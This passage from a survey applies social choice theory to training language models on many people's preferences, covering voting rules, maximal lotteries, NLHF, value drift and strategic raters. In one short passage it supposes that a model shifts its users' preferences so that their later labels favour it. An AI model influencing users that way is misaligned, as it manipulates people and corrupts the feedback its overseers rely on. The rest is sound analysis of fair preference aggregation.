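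They tested the rules on a simulated task in which an inspector monitors five warehouses, one at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse. Maximising total reward almost ignored one person, while the Borda count and the max-quantile rule gave all five similar results. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, maximising total reward scored 0.44, the Borda count 0.023 and the max-quantile rule 0.019.

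The researchers had multiplied each person's rewards by a random factor, which changes the total reward but not anyone's ranking of policies. If these factors reflected how much people had at stake, a rule that ignored them would lose useful information.

The simulation had 243 situations and six actions. Applying the method to a language model would be much harder, partly because of the computation and partly because almost every possible policy produces gibberish. Any fluent model would be better for everyone than nearly all of these policies, so the volumes would hardly distinguish one fluent model from another. A developer could limit the election to mixtures of a few trained models, but would then be setting the agenda by choosing them.

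Voting on whole policies doesn't remove the need for separability either. Rewards still add up over situations, so a person can't express a preference that the model joke about both parties or neither unless the description of the situation includes its earlier jokes.

### How one round affects the next

If later rounds of labels compare responses from the partly trained model, the winner in the colour example changes. Suppose that each round draws both responses independently from the current policy, collects unlimited labels, and penalises movement away from that policy with τ = 1:

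| Round | Highest score | Red after training | Blue after training | Green after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | Red, by 0.31 | 51.4% | 37.7% | 10.9% |
| 2 | Blue, by 0.19 | 51.7% | 45.9% | 2.4% |
| 3 | Blue, by 0.36 | 43.8% | 55.7% | 0.6% |

Red leads only while green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and the first round of training pushes green below that share. Training favours the Borda winner if it stops after one round and the Condorcet winner if it continues.

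Repeated training can still fail to find the majority's choice. In a Condorcet cycle, once one response becomes common, the response that beats it gets a higher score and becomes more common in turn, so the model may never settle on a single response.

Earlier rounds also limit which options later raters can compare. At the start, 556 of every 1,000 pairs include green, but after the third round only about 11 do. If the public later came to prefer green, the developer would have little data showing the change.

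Raters may also change between rounds. Under Perpetual PAV, someone who joins after nine rounds that satisfied everyone else would have ten times the weight of each existing rater. Lackner leaves open how rules should treat newcomers and people who skip rounds. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial delegates to stand in for absent voters.

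Finally, using a model may change what people want. Users may grow used to its style or adopt its opinions, and their later labels will then favour it. A developer who sees only that the labels have shifted towards the model can't tell whether training has worked or the model has influenced its users.

### Updating the raters

Freedman addresses the opposite risk, that a model keeps the values of the people who first trained it. Her example is an AI system built in 1956, aligned with the values of the time and still in wide use today. Such a system would be out of date and could also discourage society from changing its views, a problem known as value lock-in. Retraining would solve this, but it may be too expensive to do often.

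Her Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment pipeline starts with the personal reward models described earlier, which give each rater different weights on a small set of shared reward functions. Two further stages follow:

1. For each prompt, have the language model write several responses. A "jury" of raters' personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
2. When values may have changed, ask new people a small selection of the original questions. Fit weights for them, leave the shared reward functions unchanged, and add the new reward models to the pool of jurors.

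Updating the pool takes little compute because it fits only a few numbers per person and doesn't retrain the language model. For the vote, Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes. She chose it because near-duplicate responses don't change the result.

In a demonstration, Freedman simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, giving each century different weights on six moral values such as care, authority and purity. Reward models fitted to the raters' answers ordered 86 to 91 per cent of response pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then chose responses to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same response in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed all three centuries, the rules agreed on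 only one of the three questions. Freedman wrote the weights by hand, so it isn't surprising that juries from different centuries chose different responses. But the results suggest that the voting rule matters more when a jury is more diverse.

To keep the jury up to date, Freedman proposes using only jurors recruited in the last ω rounds. She proves that the distance between the jury's values and the current population's is at most

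(error in the jurors' fitted weights) + (sampling error) + (ω − 1)δ/2,

where δ is the most that the population's values can move in one round. The last term is the average staleness of the jury. Someone recruited j rounds ago is out of date by at most jδ, and j ranges from 0 to ω − 1. A longer window increases this term but reduces the sampling error, because it provides more jurors. With six shared reward functions, however, Freedman's rate for the sampling error implies that halving it takes more than 32 times as many jurors. Lengthening the window may therefore do more harm than good if values are changing quickly.

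The bound only covers changes that the original reward functions can express. If people begin to care about something that none of these functions measures, reweighting the functions can't capture it. The pipeline would also follow a change in values that the model itself had caused, because the pipeline doesn't depend on why values changed.

Freedman's jury votes on each prompt separately and keeps no record of earlier votes, so a 60 per cent majority that always agreed could win every time. The pipeline already has identifiable jurors, complete rankings from their reward models, and an explicit vote before each response, so a developer could add a tally of how often each juror has won and replace instant-runoff voting with a perpetual voting rule. The developer would then have to decide what happens to the tally when new jurors replace those who leave the window.

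## What changes when the result is a distribution over answers, not a winner?

A language model samples its answers, so after training on the colour example it could answer blue in 60 per cent of conversations and red in the other 40. The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules don't allow for this, because they return a ranking or a winner. Another branch of social choice theory studies rules that return a probability distribution over the alternatives, which theorists call a **lottery**. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment belongs to this branch, since a trained policy is already a lottery over responses.

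### A game played on majority margins

The **margin** M(a, b) is the share of voters who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. In the colour example, blue has a margin of 0.2 over both red and green, and red has a margin of 1 over green. We can compare two lotteries by drawing one alternative from each and averaging the margin over many draws. A **maximal lottery** is a lottery p such that, for every lottery q,

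sum over all a and b of p(a) × q(b) × M(a, b) ≥ 0.

In other words, no other lottery beats it on average.

Maximal lotteries are the equilibrium strategies of a game. Two players each pick a lottery, and the second pays the first the average margin of the first's lottery over the second's. Both have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than zero. If there are finitely many alternatives, John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that each can guarantee zero, and the maximal lotteries are the ones that do so. A linear program can find one. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. Computer scientists later rediscovered it under the name "von Neumann winner".

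In the three-voter Condorcet cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a margin of one third. The game then has the same structure as rock, paper, scissors, and the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third. Against B, for example, A gains one third, C loses one third and B ties, for an average of zero. Any other lottery loses to at least one of the three answers.

In the colour example, the maximal lottery always picks blue. Blue gains 0.2 against red or green and ties with itself, so any lottery that sometimes picks red or green loses to blue.

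NLHF, which has the lowest possible worst-case distortion when each person makes one comparison, uses win rates instead of margins as the payoffs in this game. A win rate is one half plus half the margin, so the change of scale doesn't affect the equilibrium. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF's ideal solution is a maximal lottery even when some raters are indifferent, provided that indifferent raters choose at random. Raters who tend to pick whichever answer comes first would violate this condition, so the developer should shuffle the order of the answers.

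Maura-Rivero and colleagues used an algorithm called Self-Play Preference Optimization to train a model this way. It samples several answers from the current policy, rewards each by its average win rate against the others, updates the policy and repeats. When preferences form a cycle, the policy may keep moving from one answer to the next. The algorithm therefore outputs the average of the policies from all rounds, which can converge even if the individual policies don't.

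They compared this algorithm with standard RLHF on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and asked the model for its favourite colour. The colour example used throughout comes from their paper. Each dataset had 2,048 simulated comparisons.

| Simulated voters | RLHF's answer | Self-play's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour example | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| Colour example without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
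| Three-way cycle | Always one colour (green in this run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory, but the test was very easy. There were only three one-word answers, neither method penalized moving away from the reference policy, and the self-play algorithm took the win rates directly from the dataset. The researchers also drew a tenth of each self-play batch uniformly from the three colours, so that no colour could disappear from training. With open-ended answers, a developer would need a second model to predict which of two unseen responses people prefer, and that model's errors would change the game's payoffs.

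### Which classical properties carry over?

The first advantage is that a maximal lottery exists even if every answer loses to some other one. The earlier chain of majority votes led from (2, 2) to (−14, 2), which all three raters consider worse. Over the five responses in that chain, the maximal lottery gives a probability of one third each to (2, 2), (7, 7) and (7, −6), and zero to the last two.

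It could not have chosen (−14, 2), because a maximal lottery never includes an answer if everyone prefers the same other answer on the list. If one did, moving that answer's probability to the better one would produce a lottery that beats the original.

An unbeaten lottery always exists in practice, because real texts form a finite list. If answers had no length limit and every rater preferred longer ones, any lottery would lose almost every time to some long enough answer.

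The second property is that a Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1. Among all possible texts there may well be no such winner, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the **Smith set**, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. For the prompt "Summarize the French Revolution", they imagine a Smith set of many good summaries. A maximal lottery gives probability only to answers in this set, but the set may be large. In the spatial example, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, so the Smith set is the whole plane.

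Adding an exact duplicate of one answer also leaves the other answers' probabilities unchanged. If the model produces a second copy of C in the three-way cycle, A and B keep a third each and the two copies of C share the remaining third. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) cites a 2016 theorem that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule satisfying two particular consistency axioms. One covers duplicates. The other requires that if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, their combined electorate chooses it too.

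Near-duplicates are less safe. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding one can change the lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose 50.1 per cent of people prefer A to B, so A gets all the probability. If the model then generates a slightly reworded B that 50.1 per cent prefer to both A and the original B, the new version gets all the probability instead.

These properties hold for one prompt, a finite list of answers, known win rates, a policy that can produce any distribution over those answers, and no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The assumption that win rates are known matters most when each pair has only one label, because NLHF cannot follow a majority that the labels don't reveal. In the colour example, if one random voter labels each pair, the maximal lottery of the resulting dataset gives red 48 per cent, blue 44 per cent and green 8 per cent on average.

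The lottery should also vary with the prompt. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) tested this with ten language models, 8,742 prompts and three judges. Learning separate lotteries for different prompts, instead of using one for all prompts, reduced the best opponent's average gain per prompt only from 0.42 to 0.38.

### Keeping the policy near the reference policy

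*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which introduced NLHF, keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, partly because that policy may be known to be safe. Each player in the game pays τ times the KL divergence of their own policy from the reference policy. The paper proves that the new game has exactly one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the probability of a response is proportional to

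(its reference probability) × exp(w/τ),

where w is the response's average win rate against the policy's own answers. If the reference policy gives each colour a third, the equilibrium for the colour example is:

| τ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.01 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Blue gets the most probability only if τ is below about 0.43, so under the penalty a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed the most probability, let alone all of it. The reference policy can also keep blue from coming first. If it gives blue a probability of one in a million and splits the rest equally between red and green, the trained model answers blue less than once in 100,000 times, even at τ = 0.1.

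*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) nevertheless proves that this kind of penalty improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner. The Borda count still violates key axioms with the penalty. The paper concludes that social choice theory gives developers a reason to prefer methods like NLHF to standard RLHF.

Maximal lotteries have a flaw that a penalty can help with. They violate **monotonicity**, the axiom that an answer should not become less likely when some voters move it up their rankings. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40, every answer has a probability of one third. If some voters who ranked B just above A swap the two, so that A beats B by 70 to 30, the maximal lottery becomes 25 per cent A, 25 per cent B and 50 per cent C. A gains support but loses probability because the swap weakens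 B, the only answer that beats C.

With the penalty and an equal reference probability for each answer, the same swap raises A's probability from 33 to 37 per cent at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01 the penalty is too weak, and A's probability falls to 27 per cent. A developer who wants monotonicity may therefore need a larger τ than one who wants the Condorcet winner.

The penalty does not help the Borda count in the colour example. Standard RLHF fits its scores before it applies the penalty, so if the three colours start out equally likely, red stays ahead of blue for every value of τ.

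### A bare majority still takes everything

A maximal lottery mixes answers when majorities form a cycle, but not when people simply disagree. If 51 per cent prefer A and 49 per cent prefer B, it gives A every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that, without a penalty, both RLHF and NLHF ignore almost half the population in this way. A swing of two percentage points then switches the model entirely from A to B.

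A penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes the switch between answers more gradual. With equal reference probabilities and τ = 0.1, a 51–49 vote for A gives it a probability of about 52.5 per cent. But if the reference policy favours B by nine to one, the same vote leaves A with only about 11 per cent. B's share then comes mainly from the reference policy, and would be much the same if the vote had gone 49–51.

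Xiao and colleagues propose criteria that apply to the distribution itself. One of them, **preference matching**, requires the policy to preserve the ratios in the votes. If 60 per cent prefer A to B, A should be 1.5 times as likely as B. A fitted reward model captures this ratio, since its scores for A and B differ by log 1.5. With equal reference probabilities and τ = 1, training turns this difference into a 60–40 policy, but at τ = 0.1 it gives A 98 per cent. They find that RLHF satisfies the criterion, though by RLHF they mainly mean the reward-fitting stage. If a developer then trains the policy with a small τ, its probabilities can stop matching the votes.

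Preference matching is possible for all pairs at once only if the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the votes in the colour example don't. Everyone prefers red to green, so green would need a probability of zero. But blue beats green 60–40, so green would also need to be two thirds as likely as blue.

For such cases Xiao and colleagues introduce **group preference matching**, which requires fairness between subgroups even if the overall preferences contain a cycle. They prove that the target distribution exists and is unique, but that RLHF does not reach it. The colour example suggests why. If each group's distribution puts all its probability on that group's favourite colour, weighting the groups by size gives blue 60 per cent and red 40. Standard training on the pooled labels instead gives red more probability than blue, and at τ = 1 it also gives green some probability, although no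 voter ranks green first.

### Proportional shares from pairwise data

Kim and colleagues group people by their favourite answer. Their axiom of **population-proportional alignment** requires the policy to give each answer a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank it first. The factor α may depend on the preferences but must be above zero. With α = 1, the probabilities equal the shares.

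Pairwise win rates don't always reveal these shares, but they set an upper limit on each one. Someone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so an answer's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest win rate. In the colour example, this limits blue to 60 per cent, red to 40 per cent and green to zero. Because the shares must total 100 per cent and these limits do too, the limits are the true shares, and we can find them without linked labels.

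Other cases leave more doubt. If each of three answers wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, every limit is 50 per cent. This happens when half the voters rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, but also when half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. One safe response is to make each answer's probability proportional to its limit, which here gives each answer one third. If half the voters rank an answer first, its probability is then two thirds of that share.

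Kim and colleagues propose a method that works out which shares are compatible with the win rates and builds a policy close to them. They prove that the method satisfies monotonicity, Pareto optimality and proportional alignment, and that it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A softmax version lets the developer move gradually from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner. They tested the method on recommendation tasks and language models, and report that it works on both.

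Proportional alignment considers only first choices, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so it gives no credit to an answer that everyone ranks second. In a space of 10^300 texts, hardly any two people would have the same favourite, so a developer must first group similar texts together. The grouping affects the result. Suppose the model produces two copies of blue, the developer doesn't group them, and raters split evenly when comparing them. Each copy then has a limit of 50 per cent and red still has 40, so probabilities proportional to the limits give blue 71 per cent in total instead of 60.

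A proportional share is also the wrong remedy when an answer is harmful. Suppose 5 per cent of raters prefer a response that explains how to make a nerve agent. A fully proportional model would give that response to one request in 20, and a user who asked 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting it. Lowering α to 0.1 would raise the number of requests needed to about 140. Since α must be positive, the axiom requires a positive probability for any answer that somebody ranks first.

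Mistakes cause a similar problem. If 90 per cent of raters choose the correct answer to a factual question and 10 per cent choose a wrong one by accident, a proportional model is wrong a tenth of the time, while a majority rule is always right. Proportionality makes sense only for differences of opinion that deserve a share of the output, and the win rates don't show which differences those are. The developer would have to exclude some answers before dividing the probability among the rest.

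### Answers that can differ between users

Sampling answers in proportion to their support often satisfies users poorly. If the five voters in the colour example all use the model, always answering blue gives 60 per cent of them their favourite. With a 60–40 mixture, blue supporters get blue 60 per cent of the time and red supporters get red 40 per cent of the time, so only 52 per cent of answers match the user's favourite. Giving each user their own favourite would satisfy everyone.

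For choices that affect only the user, such as tone, length or how much to explain, a developer could avoid voting by personalising the answers, for example with the personal reward models described earlier. The model could also offer several answers and let the user choose. Where variety is itself useful, as in creative writing, the model could draw from the same mixture of answers for everyone.

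Other choices must be common to all users because they affect people besides the person asking. A personalised answer may satisfy someone who wants instructions for a weapon, but the potential victims also have a stake in it. The same applies to defamatory claims about a third person. For such choices, a lottery over rules is hard to defend even when majorities form a cycle. If the model draws a new rule for each conversation, it will refuse some users and help others with the same request, and anyone it refuses can try again. The developer could instead draw once and apply the result to everybody, which would treat users equally but leave some groups with nothing.

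Many questions lie between these cases. A user may want political news that fits their views, and no single answer harms anyone else. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it. Such a limit is a common rule. Labels on individual answers can't settle where it should be, because users who would each choose a flattering news digest may still vote against everyone getting one.

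## Do the theorems on strategic voting still apply?

Nearly every result so far assumes that raters report what they really prefer, but a rater who wants to influence the model may do better by lying. A voting rule is **strategyproof** if no voter can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other voters report.

### Two theorems from the 1970s

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any rule meets this standard. Their theorem applies under three conditions:

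- Voters may hold any ranking of the alternatives.
- The rule picks a single winner without using chance.
- At least three alternatives can win.

When at least three alternatives can win and voters may have any preferences, the only strategyproof deterministic rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite. With two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the alternative that the voter likes less.

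In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it amounts to a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or can only choose between two fixed alternatives. If the rule must also elect any alternative that every voter ranks first, it must be **random dictatorship**, which draws a voter at random and picks that voter's favourite. In the colour example, it picks blue with probability 60 per cent and red with probability 40 per cent. Voters gain nothing by lying, because a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and then it alone decides the result.

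### A profitable lie about red and green

In the colour example, red wins the Borda count with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2. If the three blue supporters report blue, green, red instead of blue, red, green, the totals become blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and blue wins. Blue's total doesn't change, because its supporters lied only about how they rank red and green. Two of them lying would be enough for blue to win, while one could only produce a tie.

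The lie can backfire. If the two red supporters expect it, they can put green first, since they prefer green to blue. Green then wins with 7 points against 6 for blue and 2 for red, although all five voters prefer red to green.

In reward training, the gain from lying also depends on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose the three colours are equally likely under that policy. With a penalty weight τ of 1, the lie raises blue's probability from 38 to 43 per cent, but it also raises green's from 11 to 33 per cent. Only blue supporters who like red little better than green would gain. With τ = 0.1, the lie raises blue's probability from under 5 per cent to 93 per cent, so nearly all blue supporters would gain.

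### Do many alternatives make lying pointless?

Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness a less pressing concern in RLHF, because there are very many alternatives and the result is a set of scores instead of a winner. They also cite a 2023 paper on collective action by Hardt and colleagues, which they read as showing that about 10 per cent of evaluators must coordinate to substantially affect even a binary classifier.

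Ten per cent would be only about 12 of HH-RLHF's 115 raters, or 360 of the 3,603 in Community Alignment. *Sync or Sink* (2025), a later study of coordinated groups, found that errors in carrying out a plan affect its success. It suggests that organisers may sometimes gain more by improving coordination in a small group than by recruiting more members.

Having many alternatives protects against strategic voting less than it seems to. It makes a useful lie harder to work out, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem has no upper limit on the number of alternatives. A reward model also scores every response from shared features, so raters can push for a feature, such as praise for a political party, in whatever pairs they see, without targeting a particular response. Raters still have a motive to lie when the output is a set of scores, because the developer uses the scores to train a policy, and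 raters care about the policy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) disagrees with Dai and Fleisig and takes the view that annotators are strategic once they understand the aggregation rule.

### What one rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to influence the final policy. Each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and a dishonest rater labels pairs of responses using weights other than their own. The developer estimates each rater's weights separately and picks the policy with the highest average utility.

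Suppose rater 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Rater 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature and report (1, −1):

| Response | Features | True utility for rater 1 | True utility for rater 2 | Total if both are honest | Total if rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

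The lie changes the winner from a to b and raises rater 1's utility from 0.5 to 0.75. Rescaling every report to length 1 would not prevent this, since b would still win by 0.53 to 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off rater.

A single rater can also destroy almost all the welfare by misreporting their preferences. For example, 100 raters might each give the first of three features a weight of 0.01, while one other rater cares only about the second. Response a has almost one unit of the first feature. Response b has 0.01 units of the second and almost one unit of the third, which nobody cares about. If the lone rater claims to give the third feature a weight of 1, b narrowly wins, and total utility falls from almost 1 to 0.01.

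This example depends on allowing one rater to report a preference 100 times as strong as anyone else's. If the developer rescaled all reports to the same length, the 100 honest raters would outvote the dishonest one. But the developer would then be assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake.

### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare. Their proof turns an election into a training problem by treating each alternative as a response with its own feature. Linear utilities can then express any ranking, so a strategyproof training method would yield a strategyproof voting rule. By Gibbard's theorem, the only such rules are lotteries over dictatorships and choices between two fixed responses.

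Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite but share a second choice they like almost as much. Each favourite is worth 1 to one rater and almost nothing to the rest. Random dictatorship picks one of the favourites, which gives an average utility of about 0.01, while the shared second choice would give almost 1. Rules limited to two fixed responses do no better, because the shared second choice could be any of a great many responses, and a fixed pair will usually miss it.

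To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the policy can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others, which the two-response example above does not allow. Their method, **Pessimistic Median of MLEs** (maximum likelihood estimates), then has three steps:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to each rater's labels, and find the range of weights that those labels leave plausible.
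2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the plausible ranges.

If the weights were known exactly, the best policy would have as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each feature with a negative one. With an odd number of raters, this is a majority vote on each feature. Raters who want more of a feature gain nothing by exaggerating, because a larger positive weight can't change the sign of the median. Claiming to want less of it can only hurt them.

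With a limited number of labels, estimated weights can have the wrong sign, so the guarantee is only approximate. A rater can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by lying, where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per rater, and κ is larger when those labels cover the possible policies poorly. Wojtowicz and colleagues report 57 comparisons per rater for the Community Alignment raters with at least 20 responses. With that many labels, √(d/n) is about 0.5 for 15 features and about 8 for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. The bound also multiplies this by κ and an unspecified constant, so it rules out very little.

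The loss in average utility is at most of order √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n), where κ* measures how well the labels cover the best policy. The first term is the gap between the median and the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it disappears as the number of raters grows, which is true if opinions are symmetric around the average, but not in general. If 90 per cent of raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 10 per cent give it −2, the median stays near 0.1 and the average near −0.11, however many raters take part. The method would then maximise a feature that lowers average utility, because a median, like a majority vote, does not reflect how strongly the minority feels.

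### Welfare as a single vector

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which rules are strategyproof when people report their weights directly, leaving aside how to estimate preferences. In their model, each query from a user is a prompt with two possible responses. If α is the difference between the responses' feature vectors, a model with weights θ gives the first response with probability σ(α · θ). A person's welfare is how much more utility they get on average from the model than from choosing every response by a coin flip.

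The **impact vector** of a model is

ψ = average over queries of (σ(α · θ) − 1/2) α.

The welfare of a person with weights θₙ is then θₙ · ψ, so two models with the same impact vector are equally good for each person, however much they differ on individual queries.

The main theorem shows that the possible impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Each point inside the set corresponds to exactly one vector of model weights, ignoring directions that no query tests. Welfare is hard to work with as a function of the weights because it is curved, but it is linear in the impact vector. Choosing a model therefore amounts to choosing a point in a convex set, a problem economists have studied for decades.

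For example, suppose there are two equally common queries. The responses to the first differ by one unit of the first feature, and the responses to the second by one unit of the second feature. The possible impacts form a square, with both coordinates between −1/4 and 1/4. Three people have different ideals:

| | Wants more of feature 1 | Wants more of feature 2 | Ideal impact |
|---|---|---|---|
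| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | (1/4, −1/4) |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | (−1/4, 1/4) |

Random dictatorship would deploy one of these ideals, each with probability one third, for an average impact of (1/12, 1/12). A single model with weights of log 2, or about 0.69, on both features has exactly this impact. It gives more of each feature two thirds of the time, the same as the share of people who want it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can always reproduce the average welfare effects of random dictatorship, or come as close as desired if the target lies on the edge of the set. When there are more queries than features, the model may match these average effects without matching the votes on each query.

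Random dictatorship belongs to a larger strategyproof family called **voting by issues**. Each person's weights determine which response they vote for on each query, and each query has its own rule for combining the votes. The rule must follow a unanimous vote and must never make a response less likely when it gains a vote. Majority voting on every query is one example. Votes record only which response a person prefers, so exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect.

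This family can include more than random dictatorship because the model restricts people's preferences. Each query has only two responses, and utilities add up across queries, so nobody has a reason to vote falsely on one query to affect another. Adding utilities this way requires separable preferences, an assumption questioned in an earlier section.

### Can raters manipulate standard training?

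As an earlier section described, standard training on pooled labels can have the same average effect on each person as letting a randomly chosen rater decide each query. If raters always choose the response they prefer, and each contributes the same share of the labels on every query, standard training amounts to random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that it is strategyproof under these conditions.

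This is consistent with the colour example, where lying about red and green helped blue, because the developer uses the scores differently in the two cases. Lying can help blue when the developer trains a policy to favour the highest-scoring of all the responses, as RLHF does. If the model only has to choose between two given colours, and does so with the fitted probabilities, blue's average win rate stays at 60 per cent whatever its supporters claim about red and green. The lie then only makes the model choose green more often and red less often, which blue's supporters don't want.

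Real raters are also inconsistent, which gives them another way to manipulate the result. If their labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, every rater gains by exaggerating, whatever the others report. Someone who would honestly pick a response 62 per cent of the time does better by always picking it. If everyone did this, win rates would no longer reflect the strength of people's preferences, and the distortion bounds discussed earlier depend on that information.

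When labels do not identify the rater, a developer also has fewer ways to correct the result. Suppose one rater gives response A a lead of 3 over B, and another gives B a lead of 1. A's average lead is 1, but A wins only 61 per cent of the pooled labels, so training gives it a lead of 0.45. A developer who knew which labels came from which rater could give the first rater 68 per cent of the weight to produce a lead of 1. Without that information, the developer has to count the raters equally, and A's share of the labels stays at 61 per cent.

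Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that at most one model outcome can match all these shares, whatever mix of queries the developer uses. Sometimes none can, as with the colours. Training still returns a model in that case, but which model it returns can depend on the mix of queries.

### Tests on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from human choices in four datasets and computed how much lower average welfare would be under random dictatorship than under the best possible model. In the table, the average majority is the mean share of people on the winning side of a query. The last column comes from a separate test of how well linear preferences predicted choices left out of the fitting.

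| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Language model responses (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 80% | 74.5% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 76% | 79.5% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 70.5% | 60.1% |

The loss was smallest where people agreed most. In theory it can be arbitrarily large, for example when a few people care greatly about something that most people weakly oppose, but the datasets did not have this structure. The Moral Machine figure is the least certain because the fitted preferences predicted choices only moderately better than chance. The food dataset has only 19 participants. The researchers also tried utilities with squared features. These predicted choices better on both measures only for the kidney data, where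 using them hardly changed the welfare results.

In Community Alignment, with 2,387 raters and 15 features, random dictatorship, standard training and even the model with the highest average welfare all left some people worse off than coin flips would have. Because welfare is linear in the impact vector, a developer can require a minimum welfare for each person and find the best model that meets it. This prevented the harm but lowered average welfare, mostly because a few people's minimums were hard to meet. The method gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their minimum, so people may have a reason to overstate how badly a model serves them.

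The tests measure what random dictatorship would cost if the recorded choices were honest. They don't show whether raters would lie under another method.

### What a manipulator needs to know

The lies in this section require very different amounts of information. To exaggerate, a rater only has to choose their preferred response every time, without knowing anything about the other raters. The developer can't easily detect this, because the labels look just like those of a careful rater with firm views.

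To help blue by lying about red and green, a rater must know that red is the main rival and that green is too weak to win. The rater must also be asked to compare red with green, and at least one other blue supporter must tell the same lie. The lone rater who ruined everyone's welfare had to know which feature nobody cared about, what the others would report, and how the developer would combine the reports. Raters usually don't choose their pairs or see each other's labels, so these lies are more plausible from an organised group or someone with inside knowledge.

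These papers use models of rater behavior to show what raters could gain by lying, but they don't measure how often raters try it. Many paid raters may have little interest in the final policy. Dai and Fleisig suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than deliberate manipulation.

Payments could address both carelessness and lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, which rewards raters according to how their answers relate to other people's when there is no correct answer to check. The simplest kind pays raters for agreeing with each other, which could teach those with minority views to report the majority's preference instead of their own. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a way to weight workers over repeated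 rounds of labelling so that honest ones gain more influence or pay in the long run.

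## Does Arrow's theorem apply to AI training?

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of ranking three or more alternatives can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Some researchers conclude that nobody can fairly train one model on many people's preferences, but that depends on which of the conditions apply to training and how much each one matters.

### What the theorem says

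A finite group of at least two people rank the same three or more alternatives, possibly with ties, and a rule turns their rankings into a collective one. No rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
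- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone prefers a to b, the result puts a above b.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of a and b depends only on how individuals rank a and b.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the result always follows.

Le Breton and Weymark outline the standard proof in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (2002). A group is decisive if the collective ranking places one alternative above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. The whole population is decisive by Pareto optimality. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

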